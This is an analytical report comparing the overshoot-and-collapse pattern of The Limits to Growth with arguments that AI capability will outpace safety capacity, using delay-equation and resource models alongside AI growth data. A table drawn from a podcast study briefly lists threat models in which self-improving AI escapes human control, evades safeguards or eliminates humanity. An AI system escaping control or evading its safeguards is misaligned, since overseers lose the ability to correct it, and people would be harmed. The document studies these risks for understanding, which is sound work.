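# Overshoot and collapse as a pattern for arguments about AI catastrophe

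## What overshoot and collapse means, and how it reached the AI debate

In overshoot and collapse, a population, an economy or some other quantity grows past the level its surroundings can support, then falls fast to below the level it could once have sustained. Deer and goats often follow this pattern when they lose their natural enemies, because they multiply, overgraze their range and destroy the vegetation they live on. The pattern reached a much wider public through *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which used a computer model to argue that the world economy was heading for something similar, and that growth would end within a hundred years if present trends continued.

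Many arguments about AI catastrophe have the same outline. AI systems quickly become more capable, the people and institutions responsible for keeping them safe improve more slowly, and correction comes too late. Hardly anyone has compared the two debates in detail, so this report has to reconstruct most of the comparison. The comparison holds only as far as each part of the 1972 model has a real counterpart in AI.

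### Stocks, flows and loops

The model behind the book comes from system dynamics, a method for studying how complex systems change over time. Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pioneered it. In system dynamics, a stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as people, machines or pollution. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or drains it. Most of the arithmetic is as simple as calculating next year's population by adding births to this year's population and subtracting deaths.

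The difficulty arises when flows depend on the stock, because the stock and its flows then affect each other. In a reinforcing loop, growth produces more growth. Meadows and colleagues illustrate this with a miser who hides $10 a year under a mattress. If he instead invests $100 at 7 percent, he earns only $7 in the first year, but each year's interest earns interest in turn. After fifty years the mattress holds $500 and the account about $2,950. A stock S that grows at a constant rate r follows dS/dt = rS, which gives S(t) = S₀eʳᵗ and a doubling time of (ln 2)/r, or about ten years at 7 percent. Population and industrial capital grow in the same way, since more people have more children and factories make the machines for more factories.

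A balancing loop pushes a quantity back towards some level. Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* (2015) gives the example of a room with a thermostat, where two balancing loops compete to control one stock, the heat in the room. The furnace adds heat when the room is colder than the thermostat setting. When the room is warmer than the air outside, heat leaks out through the walls, and it leaks faster as the difference grows. The temperature settles where the two flows match.

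If the thermostat is at the far end of a long room, the furnace keeps burning after the near end is too hot, because the heat has not yet reached the sensor. This lag is a delay, the time between nearing or crossing a limit and a response taking effect. In a living room, it causes some discomfort and wastes a little fuel.

### World3 and the standard run

In the summer of 1970 Forrester presented a model of the whole world at a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants that grew out of a meeting two years earlier, hosted the conference. The presentation led to a study at MIT, directed by Dennis Meadows and paid for by the Volkswagen Foundation. Meadows's team developed Forrester's prototype into the model now known as World3.

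World3 has five main variables: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links join them. Capital produces fertiliser and tractors, which raise food output, and food per person affects the death rate. Industry uses up resources and emits pollution, which shortens lives and cuts harvests. The 1972 version is drastically simplified, with one average human population, one generalised resource, one class of long-lived pollutant, and no national borders or politics.

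Meadows and colleagues wanted to know which general type of behaviour the world system would show as it approached its limits. Their model was too crude to forecast the population of a given country in a given year, and they did not intend it for that. They compared the task to predicting the path of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can predict that the ball will slow, turn and come down, but predicting exactly where and when it will land takes far more information. They also held that the arrangement of the feedback loops matters more than the numbers inside them. Changing the numbers may shift the date of a collapse without preventing it.

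In the standard run, human values and the workings of the world economy stay much as they were in the century before 1970. Up to that year, the simulated curves roughly follow history. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, industrial output per person grows exponentially, and about 95 percent of the resources in the ground in 1900 are still there.

The collapse in this run starts with resources. Industrial capital grows until it needs an enormous input of them. As mines run down, extracting the same amount takes more capital, which leaves less to invest in anything else. Eventually new investment no longer replaces the machines and buildings that wear out, and the industrial base shrinks. Farming and services shrink with it, since by then they depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, hospital equipment and above all energy. Population still rises for a while,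 because a young population keeps growing for decades and habits of family size change slowly. More people share less food and medical care, until the death rate climbs and population falls.

Meadows and colleagues assumed enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. In their model, use grew exponentially, so growth still ended well before 2100. When they doubled the resource stock, industry grew for longer, but the system then collapsed because there was more pollution than the environment could absorb. There is still dispute over how well the model's curves have matched the real world.

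### Three causes and four outcomes

In *A Synopsis*, a summary of their book *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows attribute overshoot to three causes, which they consider the same at every scale "from personal to planetary". The first is growth, acceleration or rapid change. The second is a limit beyond which the moving system cannot safely go. The third is a delay or mistake in the perceptions and responses that are supposed to keep the system within that limit.

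Meadows and colleagues list five forms of the third cause: inattention, faulty data, a false theory of how the system responds, deliberate efforts to mislead, and momentum. The first four are failures of knowledge that better information might cure, but momentum can carry a loaded tanker onto the rocks even when its captain sees them. In the standard run, the age structure of the population creates this kind of momentum because the parents of the next generation are already alive.

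Overshoot is also only one of the things that can happen when growth meets a limit. The 1972 book leaves four possibilities open for the human population before running the model:

- It may continue growing, if the limit is absent or keeps receding.
- It may level off smoothly, as growth slows in good time and the population settles below the limit.
- It may oscillate, passing the limit, dropping back and passing it again.
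- It may overshoot and collapse.

In the collapse that Meadows and colleagues describe, a population over its limit uses up something it needs and so lowers the limit, whereas in an oscillation the population swings around a limit that stays the same. Deer, for example, eat the plants whose regrowth would have fed the next generation, so the land can support fewer deer afterwards. This lowering of the limit is called erosion, and it makes recovery much harder than the original growth.

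### The AI argument in premises

The argument about AI can be put into the same form, with four premises and a conclusion. It combines claims that recur in the debate and does not follow any one author's wording.

1. Capability, meaning what AI systems can do, grows fast.
2. Safety capacity is limited. This is the combined ability of developers, researchers, institutions and governments to understand, test, monitor, constrain and correct AI systems, and it sets a ceiling on how much capability a society can handle safely.
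3. Signals that capability is nearing or passing the ceiling come late, and responses come later still.
4. Exceeding the ceiling does lasting damage.
5. Therefore catastrophe is the default.

Premises 1 to 3 apply the three causes of overshoot to AI. Premise 4 is needed to get from overshoot to collapse, because without it a society could pass the ceiling, notice, and back off unharmed. Like the standard run, "default" describes what happens if nobody changes course, which is compatible with believing that somebody will.

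Premise 2 fits World3 least well. In World3, the economy draws tonnes of resources from a stock also measured in tonnes, so demand and limit share a unit. Capability and safety capacity do not obviously share one, so people who speak of a capability-control gap need to defend their assumption that both can be measured on a single scale.

The conclusion also has three alternatives, one for each of the other outcomes. Safety capacity might grow along with capability, so that the ceiling keeps rising. Developers might slow down as they near the ceiling. Or AI development might oscillate as accidents bring restrictions, the restrictions loosen, and new accidents follow, none of them large enough to end the cycle. Anyone who asserts line 5 has to explain why AI would not follow one of these paths instead. The explanation has to come from premises 3 and 4, because fast growth and a ceiling are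 common to several of the outcomes.

### How common the lag premise is

The claim that safety lags behind capability is easy to find in public debate, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough count of how often it appears. The paper used a group of language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of argument and had no reservations about 196. Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

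The researchers then had the models group the chains by causal mechanism. Four of the pessimistic mechanisms contain some version of the lag. The table compares them with the misaligned-superintelligence mechanism, which has no such lag.

| Mechanism, as Koçak and colleagues label it | Chains | Speakers | Where the lag comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 | Not among the steps |
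| Runaway technology outpaces human control | 11 | 10 | Technology grows faster than wisdom, oversight and foresight |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 | Humans cannot keep pace with the systems they oversee |
| Rapid AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | 9 | 9 | Safety, governance and public understanding fall behind |
| Unsafe capability scaling amplifies failure damage | 4 | 3 | Safety research gets too little funding relative to capability |

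Two of these mechanisms, with 20 chains between them, are explicitly about the lag, and the other two bring the total to 34. That is between a fifth and a third of the 106 pessimistic conclusions, assuming most of them rest on a single chain, as they probably do. The speaker counts can't be added in the same way, because one guest can appear in several rows, and the guests of one podcast don't represent any particular population. Still, the lag is clearly a mainstream premise among pessimists in this corpus, though not the only one. The misaligned-superintelligence chains go directly from great capability and wrong goals to disaster. A pessimist who reasons this way might accept the whole overshoot argument and still consider it irrelevant, because even a well-timed response may not be enough for a system with the wrong goals.

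Erosion is much less common. None of the four lag mechanisms includes a step in which exceeding the ceiling lowers safety capacity, although systems that evade their safeguards come close. Koçak and colleagues do record one chain, from one speaker, in which AI weakens people's independent thinking and with it their capacity to resist oppression. So the arguments people actually make about AI often include overshoot but mostly lack erosion, which turns overshoot into collapse in World3. Speakers tend to emphasize the size of the first failure instead. In the unsafe-scaling chains, for instance, the damage a system can do when it fails grows with its capability.

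The optimists on the podcast seldom address the lag directly. When they discuss how fast decisive capability could arrive, they most often argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which contradicts premise 1. Ten speakers make this argument, in one chain each. The optimists address premise 3 less often. In two chains they argue that developers will build advanced AI step by step and add controls as they learn, and in two more that the need for huge computing infrastructure will give society time to observe and respond.

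The lag does become central when Koçak and colleagues compare two guests. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, expects gradual progress and manageable risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their disagreement comes down to whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to risks that allow no recovery. The first question is roughly premise 3, and the other two are premise 4.

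Across all the existential-risk pairs analysed, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. This gives some support for examining the argument premise by premise, since evidence can bear on causal claims and forecasts.

### Explicit links between the two debates

Most writers who mention *The Limits to Growth* and AI together do so in passing. In *All we need is futures resilience* (2023), a Club of Rome post, the futures researcher Sirkka Heinonen revisits the book and names climate change and AI as the two existential risks that stand out today. Heinonen asks whether people can learn before a tipping point surprises them, which is at least a question about delay. Heinonen then discusses resilience, education and the use of AI against climate change, but does not ask what the limit would be in AI's case. According to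 a note at the end, the views are the author's and not the Club's.

In *The collapse of complex societies*, Matthew Butterick argues that critics of "AI doomers" overlook a serious, decades-old tradition of technological pessimism. He asks whether AI brings a new risk or another form of one that earlier writers predicted. His two examples are *The Limits to Growth* and a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. In Tainter's theory, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, but each addition takes more resources and returns less, until the society has too little in reserve to survive a shock. Tainter also thought that no nation could safely slow its own growth, because a rival would then dominate it. This is clearly relevant to competition in AI, but Butterick does not discuss the connection. He returns to AI only at the end of the essay, where he dryly suggests that some piece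 of software might invent the new energy source Tainter hoped for.

The most substantial link is ten years older. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to help develop an objection to MIRI's own work. The objection was that even if AI arrives within decades, it is hard to see how anyone could know so far ahead what to do about it. In their emails, published in full as Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had heard the book described as a failed doomsday prophecy, had also heard that its failures were overblown, and wanted to know which was right. Sinick's introduction to the project, also titled *Can we know what to do about AI?*, lists the book among about ten historical cases, along with early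 climate science and a study of nuclear reactor safety.

Sinick's opinion of the book changed a good deal. On 22 June, before reading it, he wrote that the project had been doomed from the start, since its authors were very young and seemed to have ignored the substitution of one resource for another. He also counted this as evidence against MIRI, whose staff were about as young. Muehlhauser asked him to check whether the book really had ignored substitution. On 7 July, having read most of it, Sinick reported that it discusses substitution at length and makes few strong claims, and that both critics and admirers had misrepresented it.

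Sinick (2013) published his findings on 21 July in *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, and ended the post with a few sentences on AI. He wrote that *The Limits to Growth*, like MIRI, tried to deal with a threat that the world had never faced on such a scale and that could arrive with little notice. It also stressed that people think in straight lines, so exponential growth can produce a very sudden problem. He suggested that a closer look at those passages might be fruitful. In the comments, a reader went slightly further, saying that both camps take exponential trends seriously, that society dismisses both, and that the lack of preparation makes a good outcome unlikely. This is closer to the overshoot argument than anything in the post, though it is only a few lines from a stranger.

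MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), the summary that followed in September, leaves even this out. It assesses the book as forecasting, and finds high standards of reasoning and no significant predictions that had turned out wrong. MIRI was interested in whether people can foresee and influence distant events, not in stocks, delays or erosion.

One exchange in the emails does address the structure. Sinick had supposed that the book depends on need growing exponentially while supply grows linearly. Muehlhauser replied that need will overtake supply even if both grow exponentially, as long as need doubles faster. In his example, need doubles every 20 years and supply every 40, so the ratio of need to supply doubles every 40 years. If need starts at one-tenth of supply, it overtakes supply after about 133 years.

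Muehlhauser was writing about resources, but the same arithmetic applies to AI capability and safety capacity if the two really can be measured on the same scale. If so, rapid progress in AI safety does not by itself answer the lag premise, because safety has to progress as fast as capability grows. A crossing between two smooth curves is also visible long in advance. A society that read the curves correctly and could act quickly would stop before reaching it. The arithmetic alone therefore gives a date for reaching the limit, but no reason to expect anyone to go past it.

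## When growth, a limit and a delay produce overshoot, and what turns it into collapse

According to Meadows and colleagues, a growing system overshoots its limit because of delay. A few small models can show whether growth, a limit and a delay are enough to cause overshoot, how long the delay must be, and why some systems recover afterwards while others do not.

### Growth rate times delay

The usual model of growth towards a limit is the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). Here x is the size of a population, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, K is the limit, and r is the growth rate when the population is far below the limit. The term in brackets slows growth as the population rises. It is close to 1 when x is small, one half when x is half of K, and zero at K. Because this term depends on the population's current size, a population that starts below K never exceeds it.

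In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson made one change:

dx/dt = r x(t) (1 − x(t − T)/K)

The brake now depends on the population's size a time T earlier. A herd might behave this way if its birth rate depended on the state of the pasture one season ago. When the herd reaches K, the brake still reflects last season's smaller herd, so the herd keeps growing.

The growth rate and the delay matter only through their product, rT. As *Analysis and Applications of Delay Differential Equations in Biology and Medicine* (2017) shows, measuring time in units of the delay leaves rT as the equation's single parameter. A population that grows at 10 percent a year with a five-year delay therefore follows the same curve as one that grows at 50 percent a year with a one-year delay, only more slowly. For a population that starts small, there are three kinds of behaviour:

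- If rT is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the population rises to K and never passes it.
- If rT is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the population passes K, swings above and below it by smaller and smaller amounts, and settles there.
- If rT is greater than π/2, the swings never die out.

Both thresholds come from the equation's behaviour near the limit. Let y be the gap between x and K, as a fraction of K, and measure time in delays. For small gaps the equation reduces to dy/dt = −rT·y(t − 1). To close smoothly, the gap must shrink like e⁻ˢᵗ for some positive s, which solves the equation only if rT = se⁻ˢ. The right-hand side is at most 1/e, at s = 1. If rT is larger than that, the population cannot settle smoothly at K and must pass it. At the upper threshold the gap oscillates as a cosine of constant amplitude, which requires rT = π/2, and each cycle takes four delays.

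This argument covers only populations already near K. In 1955 the mathematician E. M. Wright conjectured that populations starting anywhere also settle, for every rT up to π/2. Proofs gradually covered values up to 1.5706, less than 0.0002 short of π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) proved the remaining cases, and *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025) examines whether the result extends to other population models.

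Overshoot begins once the delay exceeds about half a doubling time, and lasting cycles begin at about 2.3 doubling times. A ten-year delay is therefore harmless for something that doubles every fifty years but destabilising for something that doubles every two. Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that delays have serious effects only if the system is changing rapidly. Their example is a blindfolded driver who steers by a passenger's instructions. Because the delay between seeing and acting is now much longer, the driver can stay safe only by going more slowly.

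The exact numbers apply to Hutchinson's equation, not to delays in general. The equation has had some success with real data. According to *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019), the ecologist Robert May fitted it to the swings of laboratory blowfly populations. But logistic growth can include a delay in other ways, and the same paper describes a version whose mathematical structure rules out stable cycles. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) reports that Hutchinson's version doesn't preserve the behaviour of the chemostat equations, which describe microbes growing in a vessel on a steady supply of nutrients. So growth, a limit and a delay do not guarantee overshoot, because it also matters where in the loop the delay occurs.

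### Limits that slow growth early and limits that do not

In Hutchinson's equation, the limit starts to slow growth long before the population reaches K. Some limits don't slow growth until they are reached. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book, illustrates this with a French children's riddle about a lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. If the owner waits until the lily covers half the pond before cutting it back, it will be the 29th day, with one day left to act. A later chapter follows the pesticide DDT, which takes years to travel from fields through plankton into fish. In a simulation where the world began phasing out DDT in 1970, the level in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 value until 1995.

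When nothing slows growth before the limit, the size of the overshoot follows from the number of doublings that fit into the delay. If D is the time between crossing the limit and an effective response, and d is the doubling time, then

peak / limit = 2^(D/d)

The overshoot factor does not depend on the height of the limit, so doubling the limit only postpones the crossing by one doubling time. Doubling the delay squares the factor.

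This formula is also an upper bound for Hutchinson's equation. The brake in that equation depends on the population one delay earlier, so growth reaches zero and the population peaks exactly one delay after it crosses K. Until then its growth rate stays below r, so it multiplies by less than 2^(T/d) during the delay.

Two examples show how much the early braking matters. In the first, the doubling time and the delay are both 20 years. World industrial output grew at about this pace between 1930 and 2000, doubling every 19 years on average, according to Meadows and colleagues. In the second, the doubling time is 3.6 months and the delay is 12 months, which is closer to the speeds people discuss for AI. Both pairs of numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

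| | 20-year doubling, 20-year delay | 3.6-month doubling, 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate times delay (rT) | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Peak if nothing slows growth before the limit | 2 times the limit | About 10 times the limit |
| First peak in Hutchinson's equation | About 1.07 times the limit | About 3.9 times the limit |
| What follows in Hutchinson's equation | Small swings that die out | Lasting cycles, with troughs near 1 percent of the limit |

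In the slow example, early braking cuts an overshoot of 100 percent to about 7 percent. It helps much less in the fast example, because the braking responds to conditions more than three doublings ago, when the population was a tenth of its present size. Anyone whose argument depends on overshoot therefore needs to establish both how long the delay is and whether anything slows growth before the limit is reached.

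Gazeau (2026), in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, models an activity, such as industry, that produces waste, and a treatment process with a maximum capacity that removes it. Above a soft threshold, enough waste builds up to make the activity shrink, although treatment can still keep pace. Above a hard threshold, the activity produces waste faster than treatment can remove it even at full capacity. In Gazeau's example, the soft threshold is 6.15 units of activity and the hard threshold is 10. If growth responds to waste immediately, the activity settles at 6.15 from any starting level and can exceed 10 only briefly. It can stay above 10 only if it grows regardless of the waste, responds to it late, or is driven by an outside force.

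### Why overshoot alone does not give collapse

A long enough delay can cause a crash on its own. In the fast example, Hutchinson's population drops from almost four times K to about 1 percent of K. For a time this looks the same as the collapse in World3, but here the population can recover because K has not changed. The survivors have plenty of room, so they multiply and the cycle starts again.

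A short calculation shows what has to change for the loss to last. Suppose demand on a resource starts at 25 and doubles every period, and the limit is 100. Demand reaches the limit in period 2, but the response takes two periods, so demand peaks at 400 in period 4, as the formula predicts. The response then cuts demand by 25 percent a period until demand is back within the limit. In one version the limit stays at 100, and in the other it falls by 20 percent after each period in which demand exceeds it.

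| Period | Demand | Fixed limit | Eroding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 300 | 100 | 64 |
| 6 | 225 | 100 | 51 |
| 7 | 169 | 100 | 41 |
| 8 | 127 | 100 | 33 |
| 9 | 95 | 100 (cuts end) | 26 |
| 12 | 40 | | 13 |
| 20 | 4.0 | | 2.3 |
| 29 | 0.30 | | 0.30 |

With a fixed limit, demand is back under the limit by period 9, at 95. The cuts may have been unpleasant, but the system can still support as much as before. If the limit erodes instead, demand in period 9 is still more than three times what the resource can then support, and it doesn't reach the limit until period 29, when both are at 0.3. Growth, delay and response are the same in both versions, so erosion accounts for the whole difference between a level of about 100 and one of 0.3.

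The outcome is so extreme because the limit erodes almost as fast as demand falls. Demand falls by 25 percent a period and the limit by 20 percent, so the ratio of demand to the limit falls by only about 6 percent a period. Changing the delay or either rate makes a large difference. If the response arrives after one period instead of two, the limit is at 8.6 when demand gets back under it. If the limit erodes by 10 percent a period instead of 20, it is still at 35 at that point, and if the response halves demand each period, it is at 33. If erosion is 25 percent or more, demand never gets back under the limit. An eroding limit therefore does not always lead to ruin, but it does when the limit erodes nearly as fast as the response can reduce demand.

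Real resources do erode like this. The economists Brander and Taylor describe the fields around Ur, in ancient Mesopotamia, where heavy irrigation gave good harvests for a while but also brought salty groundwater up into the soil. Within about 300 years, yields per unit of land had fallen by half, even though farmers were sowing twice as much seed. Gazeau gives a modern example in which the damage directly weakens the capacity to cope with it. Antibiotic residues in waste water harm the microbes that break waste down, so treatment gets weaker as the residues accumulate.

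*The Limits to Growth* describes erosion as part of collapse but leaves it out of its list of three causes. According to Natural Capitalism Solutions' summary of the book's 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, the turning point comes when worsening problems overwhelm people's productive capacity, ingenuity, adaptability and attention. Andrew Curry writes in *Re-reading The Limits to Growth* (Resilience, 2012) that a world already in overshoot can still oscillate and stabilise instead of collapsing, as long as it keeps enough capacity to repair itself.

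A loss can become permanent through erosion or because the population falls too low to grow back. The equations allow a population to shrink to any fraction and recover, but animals come in whole numbers. On an island that can support 50 deer, a trough of 1 percent of the limit is half a deer, so the herd could not recover even if the pasture were in perfect condition. The fourth condition for a lasting collapse is therefore either erosion or irreversibility. Erosion happens over time, so the damage depends on how long the system stays above the limit, while irreversibility can take effect in a single moment.

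### Overshoot without growth, and without a built-in delay

Meadows and colleagues hold that overshoot always has the same three causes. If they are right, each cause is necessary, which is easy to test by removing one at a time.

Growth is the easiest of the three conditions to remove. Suppose demand has been steady at 80 for a century, under a limit of 100, and the limit suddenly falls to 50. Demand now exceeds the limit by 60 percent without having grown. Gazeau lists events that could suddenly lower the Earth's limit, including wars, asteroid impacts and a supervolcano eruption. Meadows and colleagues might reply that their first cause is "growth, acceleration, rapid change", and that a sudden drop in the limit is a rapid change. But their wording describes change in the system, with the limit as a barrier to it. The claim holds only if "rapid change" also covers changes in the limit.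 Delay is still necessary in this example, because demand that fell instantly with the limit would never exceed it.

In practice, growth and shocks often combine to cause collapse. The Chaco Anasazi, who built large settlements in what is now the southwestern United States, stopped building their great houses after a drought began in 1134, and abandoned much of their land. The drought was no worse than others they had survived in the previous century. Brander and Taylor report Joseph Tainter's explanation that population growth had already used up the society's spare capacity. On this reading, growth left the society unable to withstand an ordinary shock, and the drought determined when it failed.

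Delay is harder to remove. Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, built a model in which everyone responds to present conditions, and it overshoots all the same. It follows two stocks. S is the island's forest and soil, treated as a single resource, and L is the number of people. With the symbols simplified, the equations are:

dS/dt = gS(1 − S/M) − hLS

dL/dt = L(φhS − m)

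In the first equation, the resource regrows logistically, at a rate g when it is scarce, up to a maximum M. People harvest hLS, where h is the share of the stock that one person takes. In the second equation, m is the rate at which the population would shrink with no harvest, and φ measures how strongly a larger harvest per person raises the population's growth rate. Neither equation contains a time lag.

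Brander and Taylor counted time in decades and chose M = 12,000, g = 0.04, h = 0.000004, φ = 4 and m = 0.1. Their simulation starts with 40 settlers and an untouched forest. Births and deaths balance when the resource is at m/(φh), or 6,250 units, which can permanently support about 4,800 people. The simulated population reaches about 10,000, twice the sustainable number, some 900 years after the settlers arrive. It then falls to about 3,800 by 1722 and about 3,400 by 1774. The actual population was an estimated 3,000 when Dutch ships arrived in 1722. Anderies and Bozicevic have published the same model as a few lines of code, so anyone can rerun it.

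The overshoot happens because the early settlers live off a stock that built up long before they came. As long as more than 6,250 units remain, food is plentiful and births exceed deaths. By the time the stock falls to that level, there are 10,000 people, who harvest about 250 units a decade while only about 120 grow back, so the resource keeps shrinking and the population shrinks after it. Each islander responds to the present state of the forest, but the forest reflects centuries of past harvests and recovers slowly. This slow regrowth plays the same role as the delay T in Hutchinson's equation.

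In World3, overshoot happens because the population adjusts too slowly. In Brander and Taylor's model, a population that responds strongly to food is more likely to overshoot, and one that adjusts slowly to a quickly regrowing resource approaches its sustainable level smoothly. With the values above, the model produces swings whenever g is below about 0.71 per decade, although they are visible only when g is far below that. Brander and Taylor reran the simulation with g at 0.35, to represent the faster-growing palms of other Polynesian islands. The population then peaked at 42,245 before settling at 41,927, an overshoot of less than 1 percent.

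Population growth on the simulated Easter Island was also slow, never more than 1 percent a year, but it was fast compared with the forest's regrowth of at most about 0.4 percent a year. Brander and Taylor calculate that even during the worst depletion the forest would have shrunk by at most 5 percent over a typical adult's lifetime, so the islanders may not have noticed.

The model includes erosion, since overharvesting lowers the number of people the island can feed. But the resource regrows, and the population eventually climbs back towards 4,800 in ever smaller swings. If M is below 6,250, however, the island can't support any number of people indefinitely, and the population dies out. Brander and Taylor suggest this explains why twelve Polynesian islands, nearly all of them small, were once settled but were empty when Europeans arrived.

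The paper is now less reliable as evidence about the real Easter Island, because later researchers have disputed much of the history it uses, which archaeologists broadly accepted in 1998. They dispute, for example, whether there was a large collapse before Europeans came. The model also leaves out people's ability to change the rules. *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, by Dalton, Coats and Taylor, explains how later economists have added conflict, institutions and new technology, which can make the cycle worse or milder. These objections don't affect the mathematical result that a system can overshoot without any built-in delay if it draws on a stock that recovers slowly.

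### What an argument about AI has to establish

Under these models, an argument that AI will overshoot and collapse has to show more than that safety lags behind AI development. It has to meet three conditions.

The first is that capability grows fast relative to the response. Whether a two-year regulatory process is slow depends on how long capability takes to double. If pressure to slow development builds gradually as capability approaches the ceiling, overshoot begins when the delay is roughly half a doubling time and becomes severe when it is several doubling times. If nothing slows development before the ceiling, any delay produces overshoot. Someone who thinks small accidents will reveal the danger is in effect proposing a gradual limit, and should expect a smaller overshoot than someone who thinks the first clear signal will come after capability passes the ceiling.

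The second condition is that capability crosses the limit. Safety capacity, unlike a pond, can grow. If both quantities fit on one scale, overshoot depends on the doubling time of their ratio, as in Muehlhauser's example of need and supply. If capability doubles every 3.6 months and safety capacity every 7.2 months, the ratio doubles every 7.2 months. A 12-month delay then leads to an overshoot factor of about 3, compared with about 10 if safety capacity stayed fixed. A close parallel outside AI is Gazeau's account of new synthetic chemicals, which industry brings into use faster than regulators can assess their safety. Gazeau treats the capacity to regulate and monitor these chemicals as another finite capacity that production can exceed.

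The third condition is erosion or irreversibility, and anyone making the argument needs to specify which. Under erosion, time spent above the ceiling gradually weakens the institutions, skills or independence that people would need to get back under it. A fast response can still save most of what was there, as in the worked example. Under irreversibility, one failure is enough to cause collapse. The pessimists in the podcast study mostly assume irreversibility, so their argument depends less on a long delay or a large overshoot. It depends more on the claim that a single AI failure could be too large to recover from, which none of these models can support.

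## What is growing, and how fast

The growth in World3 comes from two reinforcing loops, births and investment in industrial capital. Population grows only while births outnumber deaths, and capital grows only while investment adds machines faster than they wear out.

AI development has a close counterpart to the capital loop. Developers get money from customers and investors, spend it on chips and data centres, and use these to train and run better systems, which attract more customers and investors. AI systems also now do part of the research that produces their successors, a loop that resembles births. Other things equal, births per person in World3 stay the same as the population grows, but a new generation of AI may be better at research than the last one, in which case the growth rate would rise.

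### Money and computing power

The capital loop is easier to measure, because researchers can count chips and dollars. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), splits the growth into three factors. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. The third factor is better algorithms. Each year developers need only about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same performance, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Multiplied together, the factors come to a little over 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a doubling every 3.6 months.

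Hardware growth has slowed since the first rush to buy AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has grown faster still. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch counted all the chips sold to date and estimated that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of that increase, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

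AI companies can invest more than their operations bring in, unlike the economy in World3, which can invest only what it has produced. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview of its research, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw on reserves or outside money, so the pace of investment depends partly on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. Investment can therefore grow faster than the companies' own earnings would allow, but it can also stall if investors lose confidence, long before AI development reaches any limit on what society can handle safely.

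### What time horizons measure

Computing power is an input to AI development. The best-known measure of the resulting capability is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take much less than ten hours to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

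The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth was slower from 2019 through 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The acceleration may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI found speed-ups on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error.

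The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The overshoot argument depends more on the doubling time, because the starting level doesn't affect the size of an overshoot. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

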